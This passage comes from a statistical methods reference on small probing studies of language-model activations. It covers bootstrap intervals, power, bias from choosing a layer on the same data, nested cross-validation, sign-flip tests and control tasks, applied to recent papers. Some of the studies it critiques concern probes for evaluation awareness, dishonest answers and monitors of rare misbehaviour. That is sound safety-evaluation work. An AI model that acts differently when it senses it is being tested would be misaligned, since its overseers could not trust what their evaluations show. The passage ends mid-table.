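McNemar's test works only for outcomes that are right or wrong. AUROC compares examples with one another, so it has no separate outcome for each pair, and researchers usually use the bootstrap instead. Li, Ma and Wang (2026) give a detailed example in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*. They tested whether a model's activations help predict that its answer is wrong, beyond what the prompt, the answer and the token probabilities already predict. They fitted one predictor without the activations and one with them, using five-fold cross-validation repeated three times, and compared the AUROCs.

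Their paired grouped bootstrap then works as follows:

1. Keep the held-out predictions of both predictors and do no further fitting.
2. Draw as many groups as the dataset contains, with replacement, so that some groups appear several times and others not at all. A group is a prompt together with all the responses to it.
3. Compute the AUROC of both predictors on the drawn examples, and take the difference. Use the same draw for all three repetitions of cross-validation, and average the three differences.
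4. Repeat this 20,000 times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences are the limits of the 95% interval.

The bootstrap is paired because it uses the same draw for both predictors. A draw with many difficult questions lowers both AUROCs, and most of this effect cancels in the difference. The bootstrap draws whole groups to keep related responses together. In one of the two tasks, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave 8,664 usable responses to 1,508 prompts, so drawing single responses would have treated several answers to the same prompt as independent evidence.

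The other task had 1,750 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. Adding activations raised the AUROC from 0.820 to 0.849, a gain of 0.029 with a 95% interval of 0.019 to 0.039. Interval widths shrink roughly with the square root of the sample size, so 200 questions would give a margin of about 0.03 on either side, as large as the gain. Li and colleagues decided in advance to count any interval wider than 0.04 as too imprecise, and they gave that label to one of their six main analyses of Qwen. With 200 questions, the interval in the main analysis would be about 0.06 wide, so it would probably have been too imprecise as well.

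As Li and colleagues state, the interval describes the variation from resampling groups of test questions. Because the predictions stay fixed, it leaves out how much training on a different sample would change the predictors. This omission may be minor with 1,750 questions, but it can matter a great deal in a leave-one-pair-out study with 100 pairs. Resampling 100 fixed right-or-wrong outcomes gives essentially the binomial error again, without the factor of 1.28, and if all 100 are correct, every bootstrap sample has an accuracy of 100%.

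Refitting the readout within each bootstrap sample can cause the same leak as duplicate prompts, because the sample contains several copies of some pairs. Keeping all copies of a pair in one fold prevents the leak, but the sample still contains only about 63% of the distinct pairs, so each direction is noisier than the one under study. A fresh test set is simpler where possible. The readouts are then fixed, and resampling the test pairs covers all the uncertainty about their accuracy on new pairs of the same kind.

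### What a small study can detect

A confidence interval describes the uncertainty after a study. Before collecting pairs, a researcher needs to know the smallest effect the study would have a good chance of detecting. This chance is called power, and 80% is a common target.

The study in the McNemar example has low power. If B really is 6 points better than A and they disagree on 14% of pairs, repeating the study with 200 new pairs would give p < 0.05 only a little more than half the time. A failed replication would therefore be weak evidence about which readout is better. Studies with low power also tend to exaggerate the effects they find, because only an unusually large observed difference reaches significance.

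The table gives the smallest true difference, in percentage points, that a study detects with 80% power. Tests are at the 5% level, one-sided for comparisons with chance and two-sided for comparisons between readouts. The third column is the binomial standard deviation multiplied by 1.28. The last two columns use the values from the McNemar example, where the readouts disagree on 14% of pairs and have an average accuracy of 83%. All values are normal approximations, and exact tests need slightly larger differences.

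| Pairs | Fixed readout compared with 50% | Leave-one-pair-out accuracy compared with 50% | Two fixed readouts on the same pairs | Two fixed readouts, each on its own set of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17 | 22 | not reachable | 21 |
| 100 | 12 | 16 | 10 | 15 |
| 200 | 9 | 11 | 7 | 10 |
| 400 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 7 |

If two readouts disagree on 14% of pairs, a sample of 50 pairs will contain only about seven disagreements, which is too few for 80% power even if they all favour the same readout.

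## Choosing a layer or setting on the same data

Leave-one-pair-out evaluation keeps each test pair out of the data used to fit the direction, but not out of choices the researcher makes afterwards from the scores. If she runs the evaluation at 30 layers and reports the layer with the highest accuracy, that accuracy is no longer a held-out score, because every pair was used to choose the layer.

### The best of many layers

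With 200 pairs and no signal at any layer, the accuracy at each layer varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of √(0.25/200) = 0.035, assuming simple binomial error. If the layers give independent results, the highest of k accuracies is on average c_k standard deviations above 0.5, where c_k is the mean of the largest of k independent standard normal variables. c_k is 1.54 for 10 layers, 2.04 for 30 and 2.43 for 80. The table gives the expected accuracy of the best layer in this no-signal case.

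| Independent layers | 50 pairs | 100 pairs | 200 pairs | 200 pairs, error 1.28 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| 30 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| 80 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

The last column uses the factor from the previous section for leave-one-pair-out scores. If the researcher tests each layer separately at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive rises with the number of layers. With 30 independent layers, it is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%.

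In a real model, accuracies at different layers are correlated. Neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream's content, so a pair that comes out wrong at layer 20 will often come out wrong at layer 21. Suppose that the accuracies at any two layers have correlation r. Each accuracy is then the sum of a part common to all layers and a part specific to that layer. The common part shifts every layer's accuracy equally, so only the layer-specific part inflates the maximum, and c_k shrinks to c_k √(1 − r). With r = 0.8, choosing the best of 30 layers inflates the result about as much as choosing the best of three or four independent ones, and the expected best accuracy is 0.53 instead of 0.57.

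Folding AUROC around 0.5, which means reporting the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, adds to the inflation because it counts a readout that ranks examples backwards as a success. With 200 unrelated examples per class and no signal, AUROC has a standard deviation of about 0.029. Folding then raises the expected value from 0.500 to 0.523 for a single layer, and from 0.559 to 0.567 for the best of 30 independent layers. Folding also hides the leaks described earlier that push scores far below chance.

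### Other choices with the same effect

Layers are only the most visible option. Researchers can also look at the scores before settling any of the following:

- the token position, and whether to use one token or pool (average) over several
- the penalty on large weights, or the type of readout
- the sign of the direction, which amounts to folding
- the threshold. With 200 unrelated examples per class and no signal, the cut-off that maximises accuracy on those examples gives about 53% on average
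- which pairs to discard. If a readout gets 152 of 200 pairs correct and the researcher drops ten of its failures as "ambiguous", accuracy rises from 76% to 80%.

Thirty layers, three token positions and four penalties make 360 settings. If these were independent, the best would average about 0.60 accuracy on 200 pairs with no signal. This accuracy grows slowly with the number of settings, because c_k rises only from 2.04 for 30 settings to about 2.9 for 360, and because many of the settings would be highly correlated.

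Boulesteix and Strobl (2009), in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, measured the combined effect of choosing a classifier and tuning it on gene-expression data. They shuffled the labels of two cancer datasets 20 times each, ran 124 variants of ten common classifiers with five-fold cross-validation, and kept the lowest error. For the 62 colon samples, the median lowest error was 31%, compared with 43% for a typical variant. For the 102 prostate samples, the figures were 41% and 52%. Always guessing the larger class would give an error of 35% on the colon data, which has 40 tumour samples and 22 normal ones. Most of this bias came from choosing among the ten methods, and tuning added less.

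When Boulesteix and Strobl cut the colon data to as little as 60% of its size, keeping the real labels, the lowest error among the classifiers stayed at about 12–13%. Each classifier got worse with less data, but the error estimates also became noisier, and the extra noise lowered the minimum enough to hide the decline.

### Selecting genes outside the loop

*Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data* (Ambroise and McLachlan, 2002) re-examined claims that two or three genes could classify tumours almost without error. Earlier teams had chosen the genes using all the samples and cross-validated only the final classifier. With three genes chosen this way, a discriminant rule had a leave-one-out error of 6.5% on 62 colon samples and 0% on 72 leukaemia samples. Repeating the gene selection inside each round of 10-fold cross-validation gave errors of about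 15% and 5%.

They then shuffled the labels in the colon data 20 times. A support vector machine using 128 selected genes had an average leave-one-out error close to zero on these meaningless labels. When they repeated the gene selection inside each leave-one-out fold, the error was between 40% and 45%, roughly what you would get by guessing each class in proportion to its frequency.

In the same paper, Ambroise and McLachlan deleted six colon samples with doubtful labels, and the estimated selection bias almost vanished. They considered this unsurprising, since a classifier will have a low error on any dataset once the difficult cases are removed. Excluding a pair is harmless if the reason is unrelated to the readout's scores, for example if truncation made its two members identical.

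Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, repeated the comparison on pure noise, with 20 to 1,000 samples, 50 features and 50 runs at each size. In the procedure they call K-fold cross-validation, they chose features and tuned parameters on all the data before dividing it into ten folds. This procedure gave accuracy above chance (50%) at every sample size. A single train-test split and nested cross-validation, which repeats every choice inside each fold, stayed at chance. The result therefore doesn't count against ordinary K-fold cross-validation of a procedure that the researcher fixed beforehand.

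Vabalas and colleagues also moved one step at a time outside the cross-validation loop. Choosing features on all the data inflated accuracy at every sample size. When they tuned only the parameters on all the data, a support vector machine scored significantly above chance at 56% of the sample sizes and logistic regression at 2%. The gap between the biased and nested estimates was smaller when the data contained a real signal. In their survey of 55 studies that used machine learning to identify autism, reported accuracy had a correlation of −0.70 with the logarithm of sample size, which biased validation could help explain.

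Choosing a layer should bias the results less than choosing genes, because there are far more ways to pick eight genes out of 2,000 than to pick one layer out of 80.

### How much layer choice inflates real scores

The measured effect of choosing a layer or setting on the same data ranges from negligible to large enough to reverse a conclusion. In *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), the highest accuracy across 12 layers was 0.001 to 0.019 above the accuracy at layers chosen on other folds, depending on the task. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) reports smooth profiles across layers. Its three best candidate layers differed by less than 0.015 on its main score, a partial correlation, so choosing among them could not change that score much.

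*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) found a larger effect in networks trained on recordings of electrical brain activity. Across 36 combinations of model, benchmark and initialisation, choosing the layer on validation data instead of test data lowered the peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In nine combinations, an intermediate layer seemed to beat the network's output when chosen on test data but did worse than the output when chosen on validation data. In 11 combinations, an intermediate layer still had an advantage when chosen on validation data. The largest of these advantages also appeared in a copy of the network with random weights, so it was real but did not come from training.

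*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) concludes that tuning did not inflate its results, because nested and ordinary cross-validation gave AUROCs of 0.905 and 0.910 for one model and 0.788 and 0.761 for another. This is weak evidence about whether choosing a layer on the same data inflates scores. The comparison varied the number of probe dimensions, not the layer, and the ordinary version used a fixed number, so it included no choice that could have inflated its score.

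### Fixing the layer or reserving data

The simplest remedy is to choose one layer, token position and penalty before computing any scores, but the chosen layer may be a poor one. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) probed two small language models for social bias and found that the best layer beat the last by 0.9 to 6.0 AUROC points, though part of that gain may come from taking a maximum. The best depth depended on the model and the type of bias. It was layer 1 or 2 in five of eight cases, so a rule such as "use the middle layer" would often have missed it.

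A researcher can avoid choosing a layer by reporting every layer. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a study of whether models represent that a question is underspecified, reports AUROCs of 0.885 to 0.934 at every layer after the embeddings in four models, so the choice of layer can't explain that result. For its weakest main result, an AUROC of 0.686, it divides the 5% significance level by 49, the number of layers (a Bonferroni correction), and the result is still easily significant. For transfer to new domains, the paper reports best-layer scores but calls them optimistic upper bounds. That is reasonable when the claim is that transfer is weak, because picking the best layer makes transfer look stronger.

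Researchers can compare as many layers or settings as they like if they use separate data to choose among them. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cross-validated a mean-difference readout over pairs at all 32 layers on its training data, took the earliest layer with the highest AUROC, and reported results on other datasets, so the scan could not inflate those results. In a study with 200 pairs, however, reserving half for the choice makes the error bar on the final accuracy about 40% wider.

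### Nested cross-validation for pairs

Nested cross-validation uses every pair for both purposes, but never the same pair for both at once. (The method of Bates and colleagues in the previous section has the same name but estimates an error bar.) An outer loop measures accuracy, and an inner loop makes the choice:

1. Divide the pairs into outer folds, keeping related pairs together, and set one fold aside.
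2. Divide the remaining pairs into inner folds. For every candidate setting, fit the readout on all but one inner fold, score that fold, and repeat until each inner fold has a score.
3. Choose the setting with the best average inner score, using a rule for ties fixed in advance.
4. Refit the readout at that setting on all the pairs outside the outer fold.
5. Score the outer fold once, and record the result.
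6. Repeat for every outer fold and average.

With five folds in each loop and 80 layers, this takes 2,005 fits. Leaving out one pair at a time in both loops takes about 3.2 million, which is impractical for logistic probes but easy for mean differences. For each layer, compute the n × n matrix K of inner products between pair differences, K_ij = d_i·d_j, and let R_j be the sum of its jth row. With pair i set aside by the outer loop, the inner score of pair j is

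(R_j − K_jj − K_ij) / (n − 2),

so each score needs only two subtractions and a division.

Choosing each pair's layer by accuracy on the other pairs within a single leave-one-pair-out loop does not fully separate the choice from the test, because the held-out pair helped to fit the directions that scored the others. By this reference's calculation, which uses the correlation between outcomes derived in the previous section, about two fifths of the inflation remains for a mean difference when there is no signal and the layers are independent. With 200 pairs, the best of 30 layers would have an average accuracy of about 0.54 instead of 0.59. *Character Information in Language Models* chose the layer for each of three folds by accuracy on the other two. If the probes that produced those accuracies were trained on the test fold, as in ordinary three-fold cross-validation, the paper's figures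 somewhat understate the inflation.

Nested cross-validation evaluates the whole procedure of scanning layers, choosing one and fitting, rather than any particular layer. The chosen layer can differ between outer folds. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used 50 outer splits on 444 programming tasks, and layer 30 was chosen most often, in only 16 splits.

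### The sign-flip test

A permutation test answers a narrower question: how often would the same search find a score this high if the condition made no difference? For pairs, the natural permutation swaps the labels within a pair, which reverses the sign of d_i. Write a set of swaps as a vector s with one entry per pair, −1 for a swapped pair and +1 otherwise. The unbiased average held-out score of a mean-difference direction is then

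T(s) = (sᵀKs − tr K) / (n(n − 1)).

Flipping signs doesn't change the diagonal of K, so subtracting the trace removes the self-terms for any s. When all signs are positive, the formula gives the T defined earlier. After each flip, we can compute both T and the leave-one-pair-out accuracy from K, without going back to the activations. The accuracy is the share of pairs for which s_i(Ks)_i is larger than K_ii.

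The four pairs in the earlier worked example had T = 0.83. Reversing all the signs together does not change T, so the 16 possible sign vectors give only eight distinct arrangements. Their values of T are −1.5, −1.5, −1.17, −0.17, 0.83, 0.83, 1.17 and 1.5. Four of the eight are at least as large as the observed value, so p = 0.5. With four pairs, p cannot be lower than 1/8, and it takes at least six pairs to reach 0.05.

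In a study that scans layers, the test has to include the scan:

1. Draw a random sign for each pair, and use the same signs at every layer.
2. Rerun every step that used the labels, including the choice of layer, token position, penalty and sign, and any discarding of pairs.
3. Record the best score, just as in the real analysis.
4. Repeat m times, and count how often the recorded score is at least as high as the real one.

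Using the same signs at every layer preserves the correlations between layers, so the test corrects for the effective number of layers without estimating it. T is not comparable between layers with different activation sizes until it is divided by its standard deviation over random flips, √(2 Σ_{i≠j} K_ij²) / (n(n − 1)). *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) uses this design with AUROC. It splits the data by pair, swaps true and false within pairs, and reruns the scan of 29 layers for each of 200 permutations.

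A small p-value does not correct the score for the choice of layer. Boulesteix and Strobl suggest reporting the best real result beside the median best result under shuffled labels, for instance that the error fell "from 31% (baseline under H0) to 11%". The difference between the two is not an exact correction, because choosing among layers inflates the score less when a few are clearly better than the rest.

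### What the test assumes

The test assumes exchangeability, meaning that under the null hypothesis, swapping the two members of any pair leaves the joint distribution of the data unchanged. It follows that d_i and −d_i have the same distribution. This is a stronger condition than a mean of zero, because a few large shifts one way can cancel many small shifts the other way and still leave the distribution lopsided. *Robust testing in generalized linear models by sign-flipping score contributions* (2019) proves that, for sums of single numbers, symmetry keeps the false-positive rate at or below the stated level in any sample size. Without symmetry, the rate is correct only in the limit of large samples. *Asymptotic symmetry and group invariance for randomization* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion for a mean. Neither result directly covers a maximum over layers of inner products between long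 vectors, so symmetry matters more there.

The pairs must also be independent, so if one question appears in five wordings, all five pairs have to flip together. Pair differences with very large norms can also dominate K. *Generalized Multivariate Signs for Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing in High Dimensions* (Majumdar and Chatterjee, 2021) divides each vector by its length before taking inner products, and its tests detected more real effects in simulations than existing tests did.

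### Why p cannot be zero

If none of 200 flips matches the real score, p is 1/201, or about 0.005. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why. When the null hypothesis is true, the real score is equally likely to take any rank among the m + 1 scores, so the probability that at most b of the m permuted scores match or exceed it is

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1).

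This formula counts the real labelling as one of the possible labellings. The common alternative, b/m, produces too many false positives. With 200 flips, it would reject 5.5% of true null hypotheses at the 5% level and 0.5% at the 0.1% level. Because the same flip can be drawn twice, the exact p-value is slightly smaller than the formula gives, but with 200 pairs the difference is negligible.

The lower limit on the p-value matters when researchers test each layer separately. A Bonferroni correction for 80 layers requires p ≤ 0.000625, which takes at least 1,599 flips, so with 200 flips no layer could pass, however strong its signal. A single test of the best layer doesn't have this problem, but 200 flips are still few for a borderline result, since a p-value near 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.015 from the random draws alone. *From Behavior to Mechanism* also used 200 shuffles and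 reports p ≈ 0.005 for many layers, which is the smallest value that 200 shuffles can give.

### Control tasks

A control task uses random labels to measure how much a probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict parts of speech from the word vectors of ELMo, an early language model. For the control, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can predict these tags in new sentences only by recognising words from its training data. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

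A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a difference (selectivity) of 26.0 points. A neural network with one small hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The best layer also depended on the measure. ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy (97.2% against 96.6%), but its second had higher selectivity (31.4 points against 26.0).

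Control tasks and shuffled labels therefore answer different questions, and neither replaces nested cross-validation.

| Check | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Nested cross-validation | How accurate is the whole procedure, choices included, on a new pair? |
| Sign-flip test | How often would the procedure score this well if swapping the members of a pair made no difference? |
| Control task | How well can the probe learn arbitrary labels for items that recur in the training and test data? |

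A control task is informative only if whatever receives a random label appears in both the training and held-out data. If a researcher wrote 200 separate questions, gave each a random label and left out whole pairs, the control accuracy would be about 50% by design. If many problems came from a few templates, she could instead give each template a random label.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will make the model answer correctly when copied into a run without reasoning. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The paper uses two controls to test for this. The first gives every position a fixed random label and measures how well the probe can detect position. The second shuffles the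 real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other link between activations and labels. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in the other.

Control accuracy is hard to interpret when the activations make memorising easy. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the model scored 74.48% on random tags. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper argues that the representation, and not only the probe, may contribute to success on a control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the task's design. A real tagger has to decide from context whether "love" is a noun or a verb,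 but the control task gives the word the same tag everywhere, so the best possible model for that task is a lookup table.

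## What small probing studies on language models have reported

Four recent studies fitted linear readouts to language models with very little data: 100 prompts, 48 prompts, 16 pairs and a single positive example. All four scored their readouts on held-out data, so the self-term explains none of the main results. The studies differ in what they held out, how they picked a layer and how many test examples they used for each score.

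### Predicting a response before the model writes it

In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali tested whether activations reveal what kind of reply a model is about to give. He sent 100 requests to Llama 3.3 70B, including one to comfort a friend whose father had just died. Five other models labelled each reply, and he used the most frequent label. By this measure, Llama asked for clarification or went off task on 42 requests and answered the other 58. He recorded the last prompt token's activation at every fourth layer and trained logistic probes on these activations to predict which of the two kinds of reply would follow. The prompts are not paired in this analysis, so leave-one-out evaluation means holding out a single prompt at a time.

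Jalal-Kamali used five folds, chose the penalty by nested cross-validation and reran the procedure on 200 sets of shuffled labels per layer. He scored the probes by balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracies on the two classes and so keeps chance at 0.5 despite the unequal split. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.63 at layer 0 to 0.74 at layer 20 and stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76, with a peak of 0.866. He counts every layer from 4 onward as better than its shuffled labels, but not layer 0, so with 100 prompts even 0.63 may be due to chance.

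The nested loop selected the penalty but not the layer, so 0.866 is the best of 20 scores on the same prompts. This probably inflates the score only slightly, because the 11 layers on the plateau differ by only about four points. Sampling error matters more, since the binomial 95% margin is about ±7 points and would be roughly ±8 to 11 with the widening for cross-validation estimated earlier.

Jalal-Kamali also ran the probe on Llama 3.2 1B, a much smaller model that had written none of the replies, and it reached 0.72. This is a more useful baseline than 0.5 because some requests are more ambiguous than others, and any competent model can detect that. The larger model's score is about 14 points higher, with a margin of roughly ±11 if the two scores are treated as independent. He does not test the difference prompt by prompt. He acknowledges that the larger model may hold information about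 its own coming reply, or may just represent the prompts in more detail. Another model of similar size to the larger one would be a closer control.

### Stability of the fitted direction

To test steering, Jalal-Kamali computed a mean-difference direction at layer 40 from 50 of the prompts and tested it on the other 50. (He chose layer 40 because it was in the middle of the plateau he had measured on all 100 prompts, so the test half slightly influenced the choice.) Adding the direction to the activations raised the share of clarifying or off-task replies from 40% to 86%, and subtracting it lowered the share to zero. He then erased the direction, and repeated this with the halves exchanged. Such replies fell from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one half and from 23 to 5 in the other, while erasing a random direction changed almost nothing. These interventions are better evidence than any probe score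 that the direction affects behaviour.

The mean-difference directions estimated from the two halves also had a cosine similarity of 0.82 (1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles). Ridge directions fitted to the same halves had a similarity of only 0.29. Yet the two methods separated the held-out prompts about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.96 for the mean difference and 0.96 and 0.91 for ridge. With 50 test prompts, each AUROC has a margin of about ±0.09, so the differences are too small to rank the methods.

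For a mean difference, the cosine between halves is easy to interpret. (The calculations in this part are this reference's own.) Write each half's direction as the true shift δ plus independent noise with an average squared length of v. Then

cosine between halves ≈ |δ|² / (|δ|² + v).

A cosine of 0.82 means that v is about 22% of |δ|². Using all 100 prompts instead of half of them halves v, so directions computed from two independent sets of 100 prompts would have a cosine of about 0.90.

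Ridge directions can disagree much more and still give similar scores, because the scores depend only on directions in which the activations vary. For example, if two coordinates have variances of 25 and 1, readouts with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0, but their scores have a correlation of (25 − 1)/(25 + 1) = 0.92. The correlation is high because both scores depend mainly on the first coordinate.

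*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) compared directions fitted to the preferences of two separate halves of a group of 941 people. The directions had a cosine similarity of 0.37, but their scores had a correlation of 0.92. The direction from one half predicted the other half's held-out choices with 67.0% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for that half's own direction. Such a direction may be good enough for a monitor, but interpreting its weights or comparing it with another direction also requires a stable vector. Jalal-Kamali's preference for the mean difference is reasonable for those uses.

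Two directions can also have a high cosine for reasons unrelated to the signal, especially if they share training data. The table shows approximate results for a mean-difference direction when there is no signal.

| Comparison | Cosine without signal |
|---|---|
| Two halves with no data in common | 0 on average, with standard deviation 1/√D |
| 150 pairs against all 500 pairs, including those 150 | 0.55 |
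| A bootstrap sample against the original sample | 0.71 |
| 199 pairs against all 200 | 0.997 |

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares directions computed from 15 to 150 pairs with a reference direction computed from 500 pairs that include them. Because of this overlap, the cosine would rise from √(15/500) = 0.17 to √(150/500) = 0.55 even if the data were pure noise, so a rising curve alone does not show that the direction is converging.

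Using disjoint halves avoids this problem, but the two directions can still agree by chance if the effective dimension D is small. Jalal-Kamali's random directions had a cosine of 0.01, about what 8,192 equal coordinates would give. If D is only 4, two noise directions would often have a cosine of 0.5 or more in absolute value. Shuffling the labels within each half and recomputing the cosine gives a fairer comparison, but a confound present in both halves will still produce a stable direction.

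### Perfect accuracy on 48 prompts

In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) studied how language models represent politically sensitive questions. He wrote 24 questions on six topics that are sensitive in China, including Tiananmen, Tibet and Xinjiang, and matched each with a control question on another subject. A ridge probe classified all 48 training prompts correctly at every layer he tested. Probes trained to separate food from technology also reached perfect training accuracy at every layer, and probes trained on shuffled labels did so at nearly every layer, as Cover's count predicts. Frank therefore calls training accuracy uninformative and relies on held-out topics instead.

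One study trained a probe on five of six topics and tested it on the remaining topic and its controls, repeating this for each topic. This keeps matched prompts in the same fold and is a harder test than leaving out one pair. Three of the eight models scored 100%, and the lowest score was 93.8%.

Frank fixed the penalty in advance but tested about 12 layers and reported the one with the highest average accuracy across the folds. As a check, he averaged the accuracy over a fixed band of middle and later layers. For six models, this average was within 6 points of the best layer's accuracy. For GLM-4 it dropped from 94.8% to 78.8%, and for Phi-4 from 99.0% to 83.3%. The reported accuracies for these two models clearly depend on the choice of layer, though selection bias doesn't explain the whole drop, because layers differ in quality.

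Frank argues that 100% accuracy is not an artefact of the small sample, because some models scored below 100% on the same folds, the ranking of models was stable across neighbouring layers, and the bootstrap intervals of the perfect models had zero width. He is right if "artefact" means a result without any signal, though his best evidence is a different result, that shuffled labels gave cross-validated accuracies of only about 50%.

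His three reasons do not show that the perfect probes are more accurate than the others, or even that their true accuracy is close to 100%. The fold percentages suggest that GLM-4 made four errors on the 48 prompts and that three other models made one each. The category sizes printed in the paper add up to only 24 prompts, but doubling them fits both the total and the percentages. GLM-4 and a perfect model would then disagree on four prompts, with the perfect model right on all four, and McNemar's test gives p = 0.125. If all eight probes had a true accuracy of 97%, each would have a 23% chance of getting all 48 prompts right, and about two of the eight would be expected to do so. Three perfect scores and some imperfect ones might therefore occur even if the models did not differ.

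The stable ranking adds little evidence because the scores of neighbouring layers are correlated. The zero-width intervals are uninformative, since bootstrapping all-correct answers always gives a zero-width interval. In the simulations of *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), bootstrap intervals contained the true value 88% of the time with 50 right-or-wrong outcomes, and 17% of the time in the worst setting.

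The Wilson interval for 48 out of 48 has a lower bound of 92.6%, assuming the prompts are independent. For generalisation to new topics, the sample size is the number of topics. A probe that is perfect on six out of six topics could still be perfect on only 61% of such topics.

The probe may also be detecting China rather than political sensitivity, because all the sensitive topics concern China and its government and the controls do not. A probe that recognised only China would still pass the test on a held-out topic. Harmless questions about China's rivers or food would help distinguish these two explanations.

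Frank's comparisons between directions show that estimates from a few pairs can be misleading. In Yi-1.5-9B, the cosine between the safety-refusal and political directions was 0.83 when he estimated the safety direction from 8 pairs and 0.06 when he used 120. In GLM-4 at layer 6, the same change moved the cosine from −0.11 to 0.93. He attributes the differences to noise and recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs. But the 120 pairs also covered more kinds of harm, so sample size may not be the only cause. The choice of prompts also matters. When he replaced the political prompts with a broader set, GLM-4's cosine fell from 0.93 to 0.16.

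He also resampled the 48 political and control prompts and compared each new direction with the original. In Qwen3-8B, the cosine was above 0.95 from layer 12 onward, which corresponds to a cosine of at least about 0.89 between directions from two independent samples. It was 0.55 to 0.80 in GLM-4 and 0.58 to 0.83 in Phi-4. Both ranges include 0.71, the value a bootstrap gives when there is no signal, so these two mean-difference directions may be mostly noise, even though ridge probes on the same models did well at their best layers.

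### Sixteen pairs, tested on other prompts

Heidari and colleagues built their direction from the 16 evaluator-and-user pairs described at the start and tested it only on other prompts. For each of ten random seeds, they drew a new test set of 100 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and 100 from MASK, an honesty benchmark. At the best layer, the AUROC was above 0.7 in all six models.

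This design needs no leave-one-out loop, but Heidari and colleagues chose the best layer from the test results when they could have used the other 400 prompts they had for setting thresholds. The error bands cover variation between seeds, which changed the test prompts but never the 16 pairs, so the bands leave out the uncertainty in the direction itself. Splitting the pairs into two sets of eight and comparing the resulting AUROCs would give some idea of the size of that uncertainty.

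The comparison of Olmo 3 training stages also depends on the choice of pairs. The directions from three later stages had cosines of at least 0.998 with one another, but all three came from the same 16 pairs, so they largely shared any noise from that choice. The result suggests that later training hardly changed how the models respond to these pairs, though other pairs might give a different direction.

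As a control, Heidari and colleagues scored random directions, which had an average AUROC of about 0.5 at every layer. Any dataset would give this average, because a direction is as likely as its reverse and their two AUROCs add up to 1. The spread is more informative, because many random directions will separate two sources of prompts to some extent if the sources have very different average activations. The reported bands around 0.5 are narrow, which is reassuring, but the closest comparison for a best-layer result would be each random direction's AUROC at its own best layer.

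In Nemotron, a 49-billion-parameter model, the last-token readout worked only in the earliest layers. Averaging the score over all tokens gave an AUROC of about 0.3 at middle and late layers, so the readout tended to rank MASK prompts as more like ordinary use than the real conversations. A threshold set on maths problems and trick questions separated the two groups in the wrong direction on MASK. Folding the AUROC around 0.5 would have changed it to about 0.7 and hidden that the sign depends on the benchmark.

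Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that MASK and WildChat differ in topic, style and length. They argue that the matched pairs make the direction unlikely to track such features. Matching keeps most of them out of the true mean difference, but a direction estimated from 16 pairs also contains noise, which can align with style or length by chance.

They also asked whether the score predicts which MASK prompts lead a model to mention being tested. The rank correlation never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value, which they describe as weak. However, positives were rare, which limits how high the correlation can be. In Qwen3-32B, about 5.3% of replies had a nonzero rating, so even a perfect predictor would reach only about 0.39. The highest correlation for that model, 0.188, corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.74 (ignoring the sign), compared with 0.67 for the best random direction.

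### One to ten positive examples

In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, first presented at a 2025 workshop, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) considered a monitor for rare misbehaviour whose developers would have thousands of normal transcripts but only a few bad ones. As substitute tasks, they trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect spam and on Llama 3.3 70B to detect dishonest answers on MASK. They compared balanced training, with as many negatives as positives, against training with 1,750 negatives for spam and 340 for dishonesty.

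With 1 to 10 positives, the extra negatives raised AUROC on a separate, balanced test set by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. These are averages over the five probe types with the highest AUROC. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains shrank to 0.000 and 0.007. Tyagi and Heimersheim used one layer per model and fixed settings for the main results, because a developer with three positives could not spare any for tuning. A search over layers therefore could not have inflated these scores, but choosing the five best probe types by reported AUROC may raise the absolute figures slightly.

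A simple model explains most of the pattern. The noise in an unpaired mean difference has a squared length proportional to

1/n₊ + 1/n₋,

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positives and negatives. With balanced classes this is 2/n₊, and with unlimited negatives it falls to 1/n₊. Extra negatives are therefore worth at most a doubling of both classes. The table assumes that activations vary equally in 50 independent directions, with standard deviation 1, and that the class means are 3 apart.

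| Positives | Expected AUROC, balanced | Expected AUROC, 1,750 negatives |
|---|---|---|
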